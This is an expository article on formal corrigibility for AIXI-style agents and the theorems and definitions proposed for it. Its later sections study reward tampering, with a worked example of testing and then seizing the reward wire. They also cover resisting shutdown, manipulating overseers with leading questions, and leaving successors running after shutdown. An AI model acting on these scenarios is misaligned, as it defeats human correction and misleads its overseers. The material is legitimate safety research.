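# Corrigibility of AIXI-style agents that defer to a human oracle

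## AIXI, the universal prior and what a guarantee states

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people authorised to correct it, without resisting, evading or manipulating them. Proving that a system is corrigible requires an exact definition of the system. A common starting point is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does not consult anyone, but several researchers have modified it, or built similar agents, to defer to a human oracle. The oracle is a person the agent can consult while it runs, who approves or vetoes its proposals or takes over and chooses the action. The researchers' theorems all establish something weaker than full corrigibility, and how much weaker depends on easily missed qualifiers such as "in the limit", "with high probability" and "for every environment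 in the class".

### Agent, environment and value

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from reward by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, consisting of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the list of all actions and percepts before step $t$. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

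A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together generate the history. The policy gives a probability for each action after every possible history. The environment gives a probability for each next percept after every possible history and action. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, the one the agent is in.

The theory of AIXI drops the usual textbook assumption in reinforcement learning that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. Environments may depend on the whole history, hide most of their state, and contain traps, which are situations where no later behaviour can recover the lost value. This generality matters when the environment includes a person, since a supervisor may veto an action today because of something the agent did last month.

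The agent's aim is a discounted sum of future rewards. A discount function assigns a weight $\gamma_k$ to the reward at step $k$, and the weights have a finite total. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2}r_{t+2}+\cdots}{\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2}+\cdots}\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\right].$$

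The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ jointly produce. Dividing by the total weight still to come keeps the value between 0 (no reward ever again) and 1 (full reward forever). With the common choice $\gamma_k=0.99^k$, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so the agent is nearly indifferent to anything later. The optimal value $V_\nu^*$ is the highest value that any policy reaches in $\nu$.

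### The universal prior and AIXI's action rule

If the agent knew $\mu$, choosing well would be a planning problem. It does not, so it works with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models, gives each a weight $w(\nu)$, and predicts with the weighted mixture

$$\xi=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu .$$

The class and the weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. The class contains every environment that a computer program can describe. Each environment's weight is about 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and these weights are called the universal prior. An environment whose program is ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. Every computable environment starts with a positive weight. The prior is partly arbitrary because program length depends on the programming language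 or, strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine (a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer).

AIXI acts so as to maximise expected reward under this mixture. In the notation above, the rule that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out is

$$a_t^{\text{AIXI}}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big(r_t+\dots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

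It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ its length in bits. The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs that print the percepts $e_1\dots e_m$ when fed the actions $a_1\dots a_m$. The part of that sequence before step $t$ has already happened, so every program that contradicts the history drops out.
- The sum of $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over the surviving programs is therefore the weight of one particular future, given one particular course of action. Hutter leaves out the constant that would turn it into a proper probability, because the constant is the same for every action.
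- $r_t+\dots+r_m$ is the reward collected in that future up to a last step $m$. Leike's version puts discount weights on the rewards and lets $m$ go to infinity.
- Each $\sum_{e}$ averages over the percepts the world might return, and each $\max_{a}$ picks the best action in reply. They alternate because the agent will have seen $e_t$ before it has to choose $a_{t+1}$.
- The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the best first action itself, where a $\max$ would return its value.

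The agent takes that action, reads the percept and repeats the whole computation. The programs $q$ are deterministic, and probabilities arise only because many of them fit the same past and then diverge. Leike gives this form and the mixture over probabilistic environments as equivalent definitions.

The formula has no separate term for exploration. AIXI investigates something when its current weights imply that the information will increase later reward enough to make up for any reward lost in getting it. The formula also has no term for a supervisor, who enters only through the programs $q$, which model the supervisor like any other source of percepts and rewards.

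### One update in numbers

The weights change by Bayes' rule, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write as

$$w(\nu\mid h_{1:t})=w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)} .$$

A world-model gains weight when it gave the actual percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one.

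Suppose an agent makes the same request at every step, a person answers yes or no, and the agent considers only three world-models: the person always says yes (a program of 2 bits), the person flips a fair coin (3 bits), or the person repeats the pattern yes, yes, no (5 bits). Real programs are far longer, but only the differences in length affect the relative weights. The raw weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, which rescale to 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The person then answers yes, yes, no.

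| World-model | Length | Start | After "yes" | After "yes, yes" | After "yes, yes, no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 2 bits | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Yes, yes, no, repeating | 5 bits | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

At the first step, the mixture's probability of a yes is 8/13 × 1 + 4/13 × 1/2 + 1/13 × 1 = 11/13. The shortest program gave yes probability 1, so its weight rises from 8/13 to (8/13) ÷ (11/13) = 8/11, or 0.73. Its weight rises again after the second yes, then falls to zero after the first no because the program had given that answer probability zero. No later evidence can raise it again. The longest program, which began with one-eighth of the shortest program's weight, now has the largest weight. Three more answers in the same pattern would raise it to 0.94.

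Expected reward is a weighted average over the hypotheses. If each yes gives a reward of 1, the expected reward of a fourth request is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6. AIXI does the same calculation for whole plans, using infinitely many programs.

### What AIXI achieves, and why nobody can run it

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI need not be the best agent in any particular environment. The optimality claim is close to true by definition, since AIXI's action rule maximises that expected reward.

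Hutter claimed without proof that AIXI is universally optimal, but he also gave an example that limits what "universally optimal" can mean. In two environments, the first action leads either to reward 1 for ever or to reward 0 for ever, and the environments differ only in which action leads where. Any agent therefore gets reward 0 for ever in one of them. So he proved a weaker property, Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in one. Thirteen years later Leike showed that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats a single action for ever, so Hutter's theorem is correct but gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

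The results on prediction are more robust. If the true environment is in the class, then with probability one the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, $V_\xi^\pi-V_\mu^\pi\to 0$. This covers only the policy the agent follows. Leike stresses that the agent may keep a false estimate of an action it never takes, and keep avoiding the action because of that estimate. The agent can therefore estimate the value of its own policy accurately even when that policy is far from optimal.

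AIXI is also incomputable. Evaluating the innermost sum requires finding out which of infinitely many programs ever print the right percepts, and no algorithm can determine that for all programs. AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's action. Versions that come within a fixed small margin of the optimum are limit computable. Hutter also constructed a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, which he showed to be at least as good, in a provable sense, as any agent with a program of at most $l$ bits and at most $t$ computing steps per cycle. AIXI*tl* itself needs computing time of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ per cycle. For programs of 1,000 bits, about the length of one typed sentence, $2^l$ is roughly $10^{301}$. Theorems about AIXI and its relatives are therefore about idealized agents, and applying them to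 a machine that somebody could build takes a further argument.

### Realizability

The convergence result above requires the true environment to be in the class. This condition is called realizability, and game theorists call it having a "grain of truth". It matters because Bayes' rule only moves weight among the world-models already in the class. Suppose the example above lacked the third world-model and the person really followed the pattern yes, yes, no. After the first no, the coin hypothesis would hold all the weight and keep it for ever. The agent would go on giving each answer a probability of 50 per cent although the person is perfectly predictable, and the posterior weight of 1.0 would not reveal the error.

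Realizability gives a strong bound on how much worse the mixture predicts than a predictor that knew $\mu$ from the start. The mixture includes the term $w(\mu)\mu$, so the probability it gives to any sequence of percepts is at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total excess surprise is at most $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ bits, however long the history grows. Under the universal prior, this bound is about the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. If that program has 1,000 bits, the agent's total excess surprise is at most about 1,000 bits over an unlimited future. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such results do not require the environment to be stationary, so it may contain people who learn and change.

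The assumption that the agent's class contains the true environment is weak, according to Leike, when the class includes all computable environments. He notes that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and he knows of no evidence that the universe is not. Genewein and colleagues describe the computability of physical processes as widely accepted, with the physicist Roger Penrose among the dissenters. However, AIXI itself is incomputable, so a world containing AIXI lies outside AIXI's own class. The assumption becomes much stronger when a designer shrinks the class to make computation feasible, because the smaller class must still contain the exact true environment. Agents that learn to predict a human oracle must also assume that the human's true policy is among their hypotheses about the human.

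### Kinds of guarantee

A guarantee that an agent "performs well" can mean very different things in different theorems. Let $d_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ be the agent's shortfall at step $t$, the gap between the best value still attainable and the value of its policy $\pi$. Leike distinguishes several senses in which the shortfall can be small.

| Sense | Formal statement | What it still permits |
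|---|---|---|
| In the limit, with probability one | $d_t\to 0$ on all histories except a set of probability zero | Any losses at all before convergence |
| In the limit, in expectation | $\mathbb{E}[d_t]\to 0$ | Large shortfalls that recur for ever, if their chance at any given step shrinks to zero |
| On average over time | $\frac1t\sum_{k\le t}d_k\to 0$ with probability one | Large shortfalls for ever, at ever rarer steps |
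| Probably approximately correct | With probability above $1-\delta$, $d_t<\varepsilon$ at every step from $t_0$ on | Total failure with probability up to $\delta$, and anything before $t_0$ |

The first three concern only the tail of the history, so none of them constrains what the agent does in its first billion steps. The fourth gives a specific time, $t_0$, but Leike thinks concrete results of this kind are probably impossible for a class as large as all computable environments.

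In one of his examples, an agent has two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and it pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes 20 bad pulls in the first million steps. Its average shortfall goes to zero, but its shortfall at each step does not, because it is still 1 at every bad pull. Twenty bad steps in a million are harmless if the aim is reward, but even one may be unacceptable if the bad action is disabling the off-switch.

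Convergence in expectation has a similar gap. Suppose an agent misbehaves at each step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently of the other steps. The chance of misbehaviour at a given step goes to zero, but the expected number of incidents in the first million steps is about 14, and with probability one there are infinitely many. To get "never, with probability at least $1-\delta$", the chances at all steps must add up to no more than $\delta$, for instance $\delta/2$ at the first step, $\delta/4$ at the second, and so on. A safety property usually requires this last form of guarantee, which has to hold from the first step onwards. A bound on the expected total is weaker. If the expected number of bad events is 5, a single run may still contain 100 of them, and in general we can conclude only that the chance of 100 or more is at most 5 per cent.

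AIXI is optimal in expectation under its own mixture $\xi$, which represents the agent's beliefs. The senses in the table instead use the true environment $\mu$ and must hold for every $\mu$ in the class. A bound under $\xi$ implies a weaker bound under $\mu$, because $\xi$ gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. An event with probability $p$ under the mixture therefore has true probability at most $p/w(\mu)$. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, so that $w(\mu) = 2^{-1000}$, a mixture probability of one in a million gives no useful bound. The mixture probability would have to be below $2^{-1000}/100$ to guarantee a true probability under 1 per cent.

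A guarantee also depends on its benchmark and its class of environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the optimal value in every environment in the class. This standard is demanding and pushes an agent to try dangerous things. A lower benchmark is mentor-level performance, which means doing at least as well in the limit as a mentor, a human oracle who chooses the action when the agent hands over control. Other theorems show that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $m$, where regret is the total reward the best policy would have collected over those steps minus the total the agent collected. Hutter's pair of environments rules this out in general, because a wrong first action loses the agent a full unit of reward at every step. These regret bounds therefore come with a restriction on the class, such as an assumption that the agent can recover from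 mistakes, or with some source of help.

### Three things called an oracle

The word "oracle" has three unrelated uses in this literature. One is the human oracle, a person whom the agent consults, and each consultation is called a query. An approval oracle answers yes or no to an action the agent proposes, while a mentor picks the action for the agent. The person can be slow, tired or mistaken, and the theorems differ in how much of this they allow for.

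In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can answer. Meulemans and colleagues give the standard example of a halting oracle, which reports whether a given program ever stops. They also discuss reflective oracles, which answer questions about the output probabilities of machines that have access to the same oracle. Researchers use reflective oracles to define agents that can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. When an agent is described as "computable with an oracle", the oracle is this kind of device, not a person.

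The third use comes from AI safety, where an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions from humans. A human oracle instead answers questions from the machine.

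## What corrigibility requires of such an agent

A veto works only if the agent lets it take effect. Even an agent that leaves its off-switch alone can defeat a veto by misleading the person who would give it, or by building a second machine that the veto does not reach. A definition of corrigibility therefore has to cover more than obedience. Researchers have proposed several definitions and disagree about whether the word describes an agent's incentives, its behaviour or its general attitude to the people in charge.

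### The desiderata of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion with four informal conditions. A corrigible agent

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage;
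- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it while it modifies itself or builds new systems, and so creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

To get something that a proof could handle, they narrowed the question to one button and three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation $o$ that reveals which. Then the agent takes a last action $a_2$. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function $U(a_1,o,a_2)$. The programmers have two ingredients for $U$: a function $U_N$, which is a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals, and a function $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. They need to combine these into a $U$ that meets five desiderata:

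1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

The agent must not cause the shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent that gains from being shut down but cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm until somebody presses it.

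The formal list is narrower than the informal one. It covers deception only when the deception changes whether anyone presses the button, and it has no separate requirement to repair a broken button. It also covers only incentives, and an agent with no incentive to disable the button may still disable it by accident.

Soares and colleagues found no function that met all five desiderata, and the last two conflict. An agent that pursues $U_N$ exactly until someone presses the shutdown button will devote no resources to keeping its successors stoppable, because $U_N$ assigns no value to that. But an agent that puts stoppability above everything else might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

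### Shutdown instructability

Eight years later Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, replaced incentives with conditions on behaviour. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot makes a first decision $D_1$, which shapes the conversation. The user then makes a request $H$, where $H=0$ means "shut down". The chatbot makes a second decision $D_2$, such as whether to comply or open a new chat window. $S$ records what actually happens, and $S=0$ means that the system and all its subagents have shut down. $U$ is the user's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy $\pi$ is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

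- Obedience: $P^\pi(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$. The "do" means that we set the request to "shut down" by hand, whatever would have led up to it. The agent must therefore obey even requests that it would never have received in the normal course of events.
- Vigilance: with probability one, if $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U\mid pa^H]<\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}\mid pa^H]$ then $H=0$. Here $pa^H$ is the information the human has when deciding, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility that would follow a shutdown. In words, the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue is worse on average, given what the human can see.
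- Caution: $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$. People can shut the agent down without ending up below the neutral level.

Without the caution requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by taking over an electricity network. Shutting it down would then be worse than letting it continue, so a vigilant human would never ask for a shutdown.

The three conditions together imply that the agent's policy has non-negative expected utility for the human. The proof divides the possible situations by what the human sees. In those where continuing is worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for a shutdown and the obedient agent stops, so the utility equals that of a shutdown. In all the others, continuing is at least as good as a shutdown. The overall expected utility is therefore at least $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}]$, which is non-negative by the caution condition.

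Carey and Everitt also define a weak version of obedience, which requires the agent to obey only the requests that actually occur. An agent that would ignore a shutdown request, and ensures that no one ever makes one, meets this weak definition but not the full one.

Shutdown alignment is a separate requirement, under which the agent shuts down whenever it ought to, whatever the human says. In one example, a chatbot's policy is to manipulate the user, work out what the user really values and then do the opposite of what the user requests, yet it still shuts down in exactly the right cases. If the user's values change and the user simply wants the chatbot to obey, that policy yields an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Obedience and vigilance do protect a human whose values change, as long as the human stays vigilant after the change.

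Whether an agent is shutdown instructable depends on the human as well as the program. The same software can meet the conditions with an attentive operator and fail them with a tired one, which makes the property hard to prove from the software alone. However, the conditions can be tested without looking inside the agent, and they apply to agents that do not maximise any utility function.

### An agent that keeps its overseer in control

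The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the word much more broadly, with an off-switch as only a small part of what it covers. In a post also titled *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) describes an agent that helps its overseer find out whether the AI is the right one, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what the AI does, make better decisions, and acquire resources while keeping effective control of them. The agent also helps ensure that AI systems continue to do these things.

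Christiano expects corrigible behaviour from an "act-based" agent, which considers the overseer's short-term preferences about each act. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that, so its incentives don't need to be delicately balanced. One version consults predictions of how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?", so it closely resembles an agent with an approval oracle. Christiano argues that if the agent is considering an action precisely because it would mislead the overseer, then predicting the overseer's objection is easy compared with devising the deception.

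Christiano also thinks that a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible, because an agent with only an approximate idea of the overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. He calls this a broad basin of attraction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, doubts it. He argues that corrigibility may seem easy only from a human point of view, and that a system that seems corrigible at a low level of intelligence may behave very differently at a higher one. Christiano rejects that argument but grants that learned corrigibility cannot protect against failures of the learning itself, and he describes his case as "not at all formal".

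Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal (CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target"). On this view, obedience, transparency, low impact and willingness to shut down all follow from the single aim of letting the principal find and fix the agent's flaws. Harms thinks it is probably a mistake to train for corrigibility as one desirable property among many, because the other goals give the agent the usual reasons to resist correction.

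Harms also offered a formula for the principal's power, but withdrew it in 2025. An agent could score well on it by serving people's expressed preferences only when these differed from their real values, and wrecking the world when the two matched, as they normally do. So neither Christiano's notion nor Harms's can yet serve as the conclusion of a theorem, although both describe what people want from a corrigible agent better than the button model does.

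### Four weaker properties

The theorems about AIXI-style agents each establish one or another of four properties that are easier to state and prove than these definitions. None establishes that an agent fully satisfies any of the definitions.

An agent is indifferent to correction if, for every first action $a_1$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{press};a_1]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{no press};a_1].$$

An indifferent agent does equally well on average whether or not its switch is pressed, so it gains nothing by merely making a press more or less likely. But it can still gain by arranging for the press to come after bad luck, and Soares and colleagues showed that this violates the requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press. They also showed that their indifferent agent will not give up even a tiny amount of utility to keep its successors stoppable. Arbital's article *Utility indifference*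 lists preserving the switch among the goals of this research, so the term "utility indifference" covers more than the construction achieves.

An agent lacks ambition outside its box, a sealed room, if nothing that happens outside the room can change the reward it expects. It then values two plans equally if they have the same effects inside the room, even if only one makes it rich. It therefore has no reason to seek money, allies or copies of itself. But the definition does not limit side effects. It also does not cover the operator in the room, whom the agent may well have reason to flatter or deceive for reward.

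Avoidance of unprecedented events means that, for a given event $E$ such as "the off-switch stops working", with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent never causes $E$ for the first time at any point in its life, so if $E$ ever happens, it first happens while the mentor is in control. The guarantee no longer applies once $E$ has happened. For example, if a mentor once disables an alarm for maintenance, the guarantee no longer covers disabled alarms, unless the event's description distinguishes maintenance from sabotage.

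An agent that defers under uncertainty hands control to the human whenever the hypotheses it finds plausible disagree by more than some threshold about what to do. The human therefore speaks only when the agent asks. But a shutdown command usually comes unasked, and the agent may be confident when it arrives. If the agent's only remaining hypothesis is false, the agent will be confident and wrong, with no disagreement to trigger a query.

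The table compares the four properties with the desiderata of 2015, putting the two about preventing and causing a press in one column.

| Property | Stops when told | No incentive to prevent or cause a press | Successors also stop | Otherwise does its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference to correction | Yes, if the designers add a reward for shutdown | Partly: it can still gain by tying a press to bad luck | No | Yes |
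| No ambition outside the box | No | Partly: it has no use for outside power, but may manipulate the operator | Partly: it has no motive to build one outside | Yes, for tasks that fit in the box |
| No unprecedented events | Only if ignoring a command would be a first | Only if tampering would be a first | Only if an unstoppable successor would be a first | No |
| Deferral under uncertainty | No | Only while it is unsure | Only while it is unsure | No |

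The last column has a "no" for two of the properties because an agent can have them without accomplishing anything. Researchers have to prove separately that the agent is useful.

### Hard cases

An agent could ask permission for everything but word each question to get a yes. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) compares such an agent to a valet whose ageing employer wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The employer has no time to see every photograph, so the valet can decide how the money is divided by choosing which ones lie on top. Armstrong argues that banning particular tricks will not help if an AI can lead a person to the same decision through a pleasant conversation.

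Christiano replied that the overseer can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. The AI must then either answer honestly and accept correction or tell elaborate lies, and he sees no unclear cases between the two. Such cases do seem to exist. Armstrong pointed out that the valet could truthfully answer that he is helping his employer write the will. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, described an AI that answers every question sincerely but overrates certain kinds of moral argument, and so persuades its user of something false. An AI that defers to its current user then has no reason to correct that false belief.

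Shutdown instructability does not exclude the leading question either. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's proposals are worth +1 to the person and the tenth is worth −5, while a refusal is worth 0 and counts as a shutdown request. With plain descriptions, the person refuses the bad proposals and gets 0.9 on average. If the agent instead words all its proposals so that they look alike, their average value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This is above zero, so a person who never refuses counts as vigilant. The agent is also obedient and cautious, so it meets the full definition even though the person has approved every harmful proposal. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot escape shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information. On their formal definition, that is true only if the hidden harm is large enough to push the average below zero. They do accept that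 the definition permits some manipulation when good deeds outweigh it, and give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

Their definition does better with an agent that obeys the shutdown command but has left a successor running. The agent's decision to comply, $D_2$, is separate from the event $S=0$, which requires every subagent to stop, so this agent fails obedience however promptly it switches itself off. It also violates the fourth desideratum of 2015. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal by Stuart Russell and Patrick LaVictoire, describes an automated scientist spread over many computers that shuts down safely on command while its subagents go on running the laboratories. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four authors of the 2015 paper worked.)

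The same case exposes a weakness in AIXI's framework, which treats a successor as part of the environment. A theorem that the agent takes no harmful action after shutdown is therefore true of the automated scientist but useless, because it does not cover the successor's actions. The proposal criticises the strict division between agent and environment as too restrictive for studying corrigibility, because a real machine can also affect the world through side channels and take control of its own reward channel.

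An agent that always shuts down is fully shutdown instructable as long as the world is no worse than neutral without it. Its $U$ and $U_{S=0}$ are the same, so continuing is never worse than stopping and every human counts as vigilant. Obedience holds automatically because the agent shuts down whatever the human says. It also has no ambition, sets no precedents and defers fully if the designers add a rule to consult the human about every step. Of the definitions above, the 2015 list excludes this agent most plainly, because the fifth desideratum requires it to pursue $U_N$ when nobody has pressed the button. Inaction is also not always safe. For example, an agent that stops while it is running an electricity network fails the test of caution.

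An agent that perfectly imitates a human mentor will resist shutdown whenever the mentor would in its position. If the mentor would disconnect the off-switch one time in a thousand to finish an important job, so will the agent. It therefore fails obedience, which requires compliance with probability one. Better learning makes the agent reproduce this habit more accurately. Deferral does not prevent it, because the agent is not uncertain about how the mentor would behave, and disconnecting the switch is no longer unprecedented once the mentor has done it. The problem may also go unnoticed for a long time, since ordinary demonstrations contain few attempts to shut the mentor down.

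An act-based agent of the kind Christiano describes may behave differently from an agent that imitates the same human. It predicts what the overseer would approve of, and people often disapprove of a machine that does what they would have done themselves. Deferring to a person's judgement is therefore a different safety property from deferring to their habits. It also matters which person the agent defers to, because the mentor who supplies the demonstrations may not be the principal who has the authority to shut the agent down.

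### Corrigibility and capability together

A useful result has to establish two claims about one agent, under one set of assumptions. With $\pi_h$ for the mentor's policy, they might read

$$P_\mu^\pi(\text{the agent ever resists correction})\le\delta,\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi_h}(h_{<t})\big)\ge 0 ,$$

where the second holds with probability one and amounts to mentor-level performance.

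Corrigibility and reward maximisation are each easy to guarantee separately. A machine that does nothing never resists correction, and AIXI maximises expected reward under its prior by construction, although this alone does not establish how it treats a supervisor.

An agent can satisfy both claims trivially by handing every decision to the mentor. It then performs exactly as well as the mentor and resists correction only if the mentor does, but it is worthless because the mentor does all the work. The capability claim must therefore also require either performance above the mentor's or a limit on queries, such as a finite expected number over the agent's lifetime.

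Carey and Everitt combine both requirements into a single rule, which is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three, the rule returns a shutdown instructable one. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a correctable one.

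Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. This is again a condition on incentives, as in 2015, and it leaves open how much performance an agent should give up to remain correctable. Hudson wrote in October 2025 that the literature still had not specified a goal that was both corrigible and competitive with non-corrigible goals, and offered a way of transforming goals to fill that gap.

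## Why AIXI would resist correction, and attempts to fix its objective

AIXI's action rule contains no term for a supervisor, so whether it accepts correction depends only on the reward it expects from doing so. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take control of the process that delivers its reward, and would then have a reason to keep people away from it. Critics dispute whether the argument applies to the systems developers actually train. Other researchers have tried to change the agent's objective, but each design relies on something AIXI lacks.

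### The argument, premise by premise

The argument concerns an agent that plans far ahead in an unfamiliar environment and has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose the reward is a person's approval. A supervisor looks at the agent's work and presses "yes" or "no", and a wire carries the answer to the agent as a reward of 1 or 0. (Approval here is a payment. A supervisor whose "yes" merely unlocks an action is a different arrangement.)

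Two world-models fit everything the agent has observed so far. In the judgement model, reward depends on the supervisor's opinion of the work. In the signal model, reward depends on the signal the agent receives, whatever its source. The models predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the signal, so until then Bayesian updating does not change their relative weights. Cohen and colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity" in the data about the goal. More feedback does not resolve it, because all feedback, even a penalty for tampering, has to reach the agent as a signal.

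The rest of the argument needs six premises.

1. The agent thinks of both models, because it generates hypotheses at least as well as a person does. AIXI meets this premise automatically: both models are computable, so both start with positive weight.
2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly. AIXI does this by construction.
3. The agent has no strong bias against the signal model. In AIXI's case, the bias is the difference in length between the two shortest programs. Both programs have to describe the supervisor and the wire, and they differ in which of the two they read the reward from. The difference is therefore probably small, although nobody can compute it.
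4. Some experiment separates the models and costs little under either of them.
5. Intervention is possible. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. A program that can only output chess moves may have no way to reach the wire, but one with internet access could pay somebody to do it.
6. The agent would probably win a contest with the people trying to stop it, because a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker player at any winnable game.

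The fifth and sixth premises are judgements about what is likely in the physical world, so the argument is not a theorem. If all six hold, the agent runs the experiment, finds that forging a "yes" produces reward, and takes over the wire. Its future reward then depends on keeping control of the wire, so a supervisor who might cut the power or install a new reward system is a threat. The agent can always make losing the wire slightly less likely by adding another guard or power supply, so its demand for resources has no natural limit. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

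An agent can intervene in places other than the wire. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also covers tampering with the program that computes the reward and with the human feedback that trains this program. An agent that controls the feedback can train the program to always return the maximum reward. The paper compares such tampering to a 1954 experiment in which researchers put an electrode into the pleasure centre of a rat's brain. Flattering or deceiving the supervisor has much the same effect, and a secure wire does not prevent it, because the supervisor really does press "yes".

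### A worked example

Suppose the agent has 100 steps left, values reward at each step equally, and gives the signal model and the judgement model a weight of one half each. Honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step under both models. Seizing the wire is irreversible and takes 10 steps, during which the agent gets no reward. Afterwards it gets 1 per step if the signal model is true, and nothing if the judgement model is true, because the supervisor disapproves. The agent can also spend one step on a test, sending itself a forged "yes" to see whether the reward arrives. We conservatively assume that the test step yields no reward under either model.

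| Plan | Total if the signal model is true | Total if the judgement model is true | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Seize the wire at once | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Test for one step, then choose | 89 | 79.2 | 84.1 |

After the test, 99 steps remain. If the forged signal produced reward, the agent seizes the wire and receives 1 on each of the last 89 steps. If it did not, the agent goes back to work and receives 99 × 0.8 = 79.2. Seizing the wire without testing has a lower expected reward than working, but the test makes seizure attractive by removing the risk. An agent that looks safe because it is unsure may therefore stop being safe after one experiment that sacrifices little reward.

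The result of the test is not really in doubt for AIXI, because its reward is by definition the number in its percept. A successful forgery therefore increases its reward. The judgement model then loses most or all of its weight, and the agent has no further reason to work.

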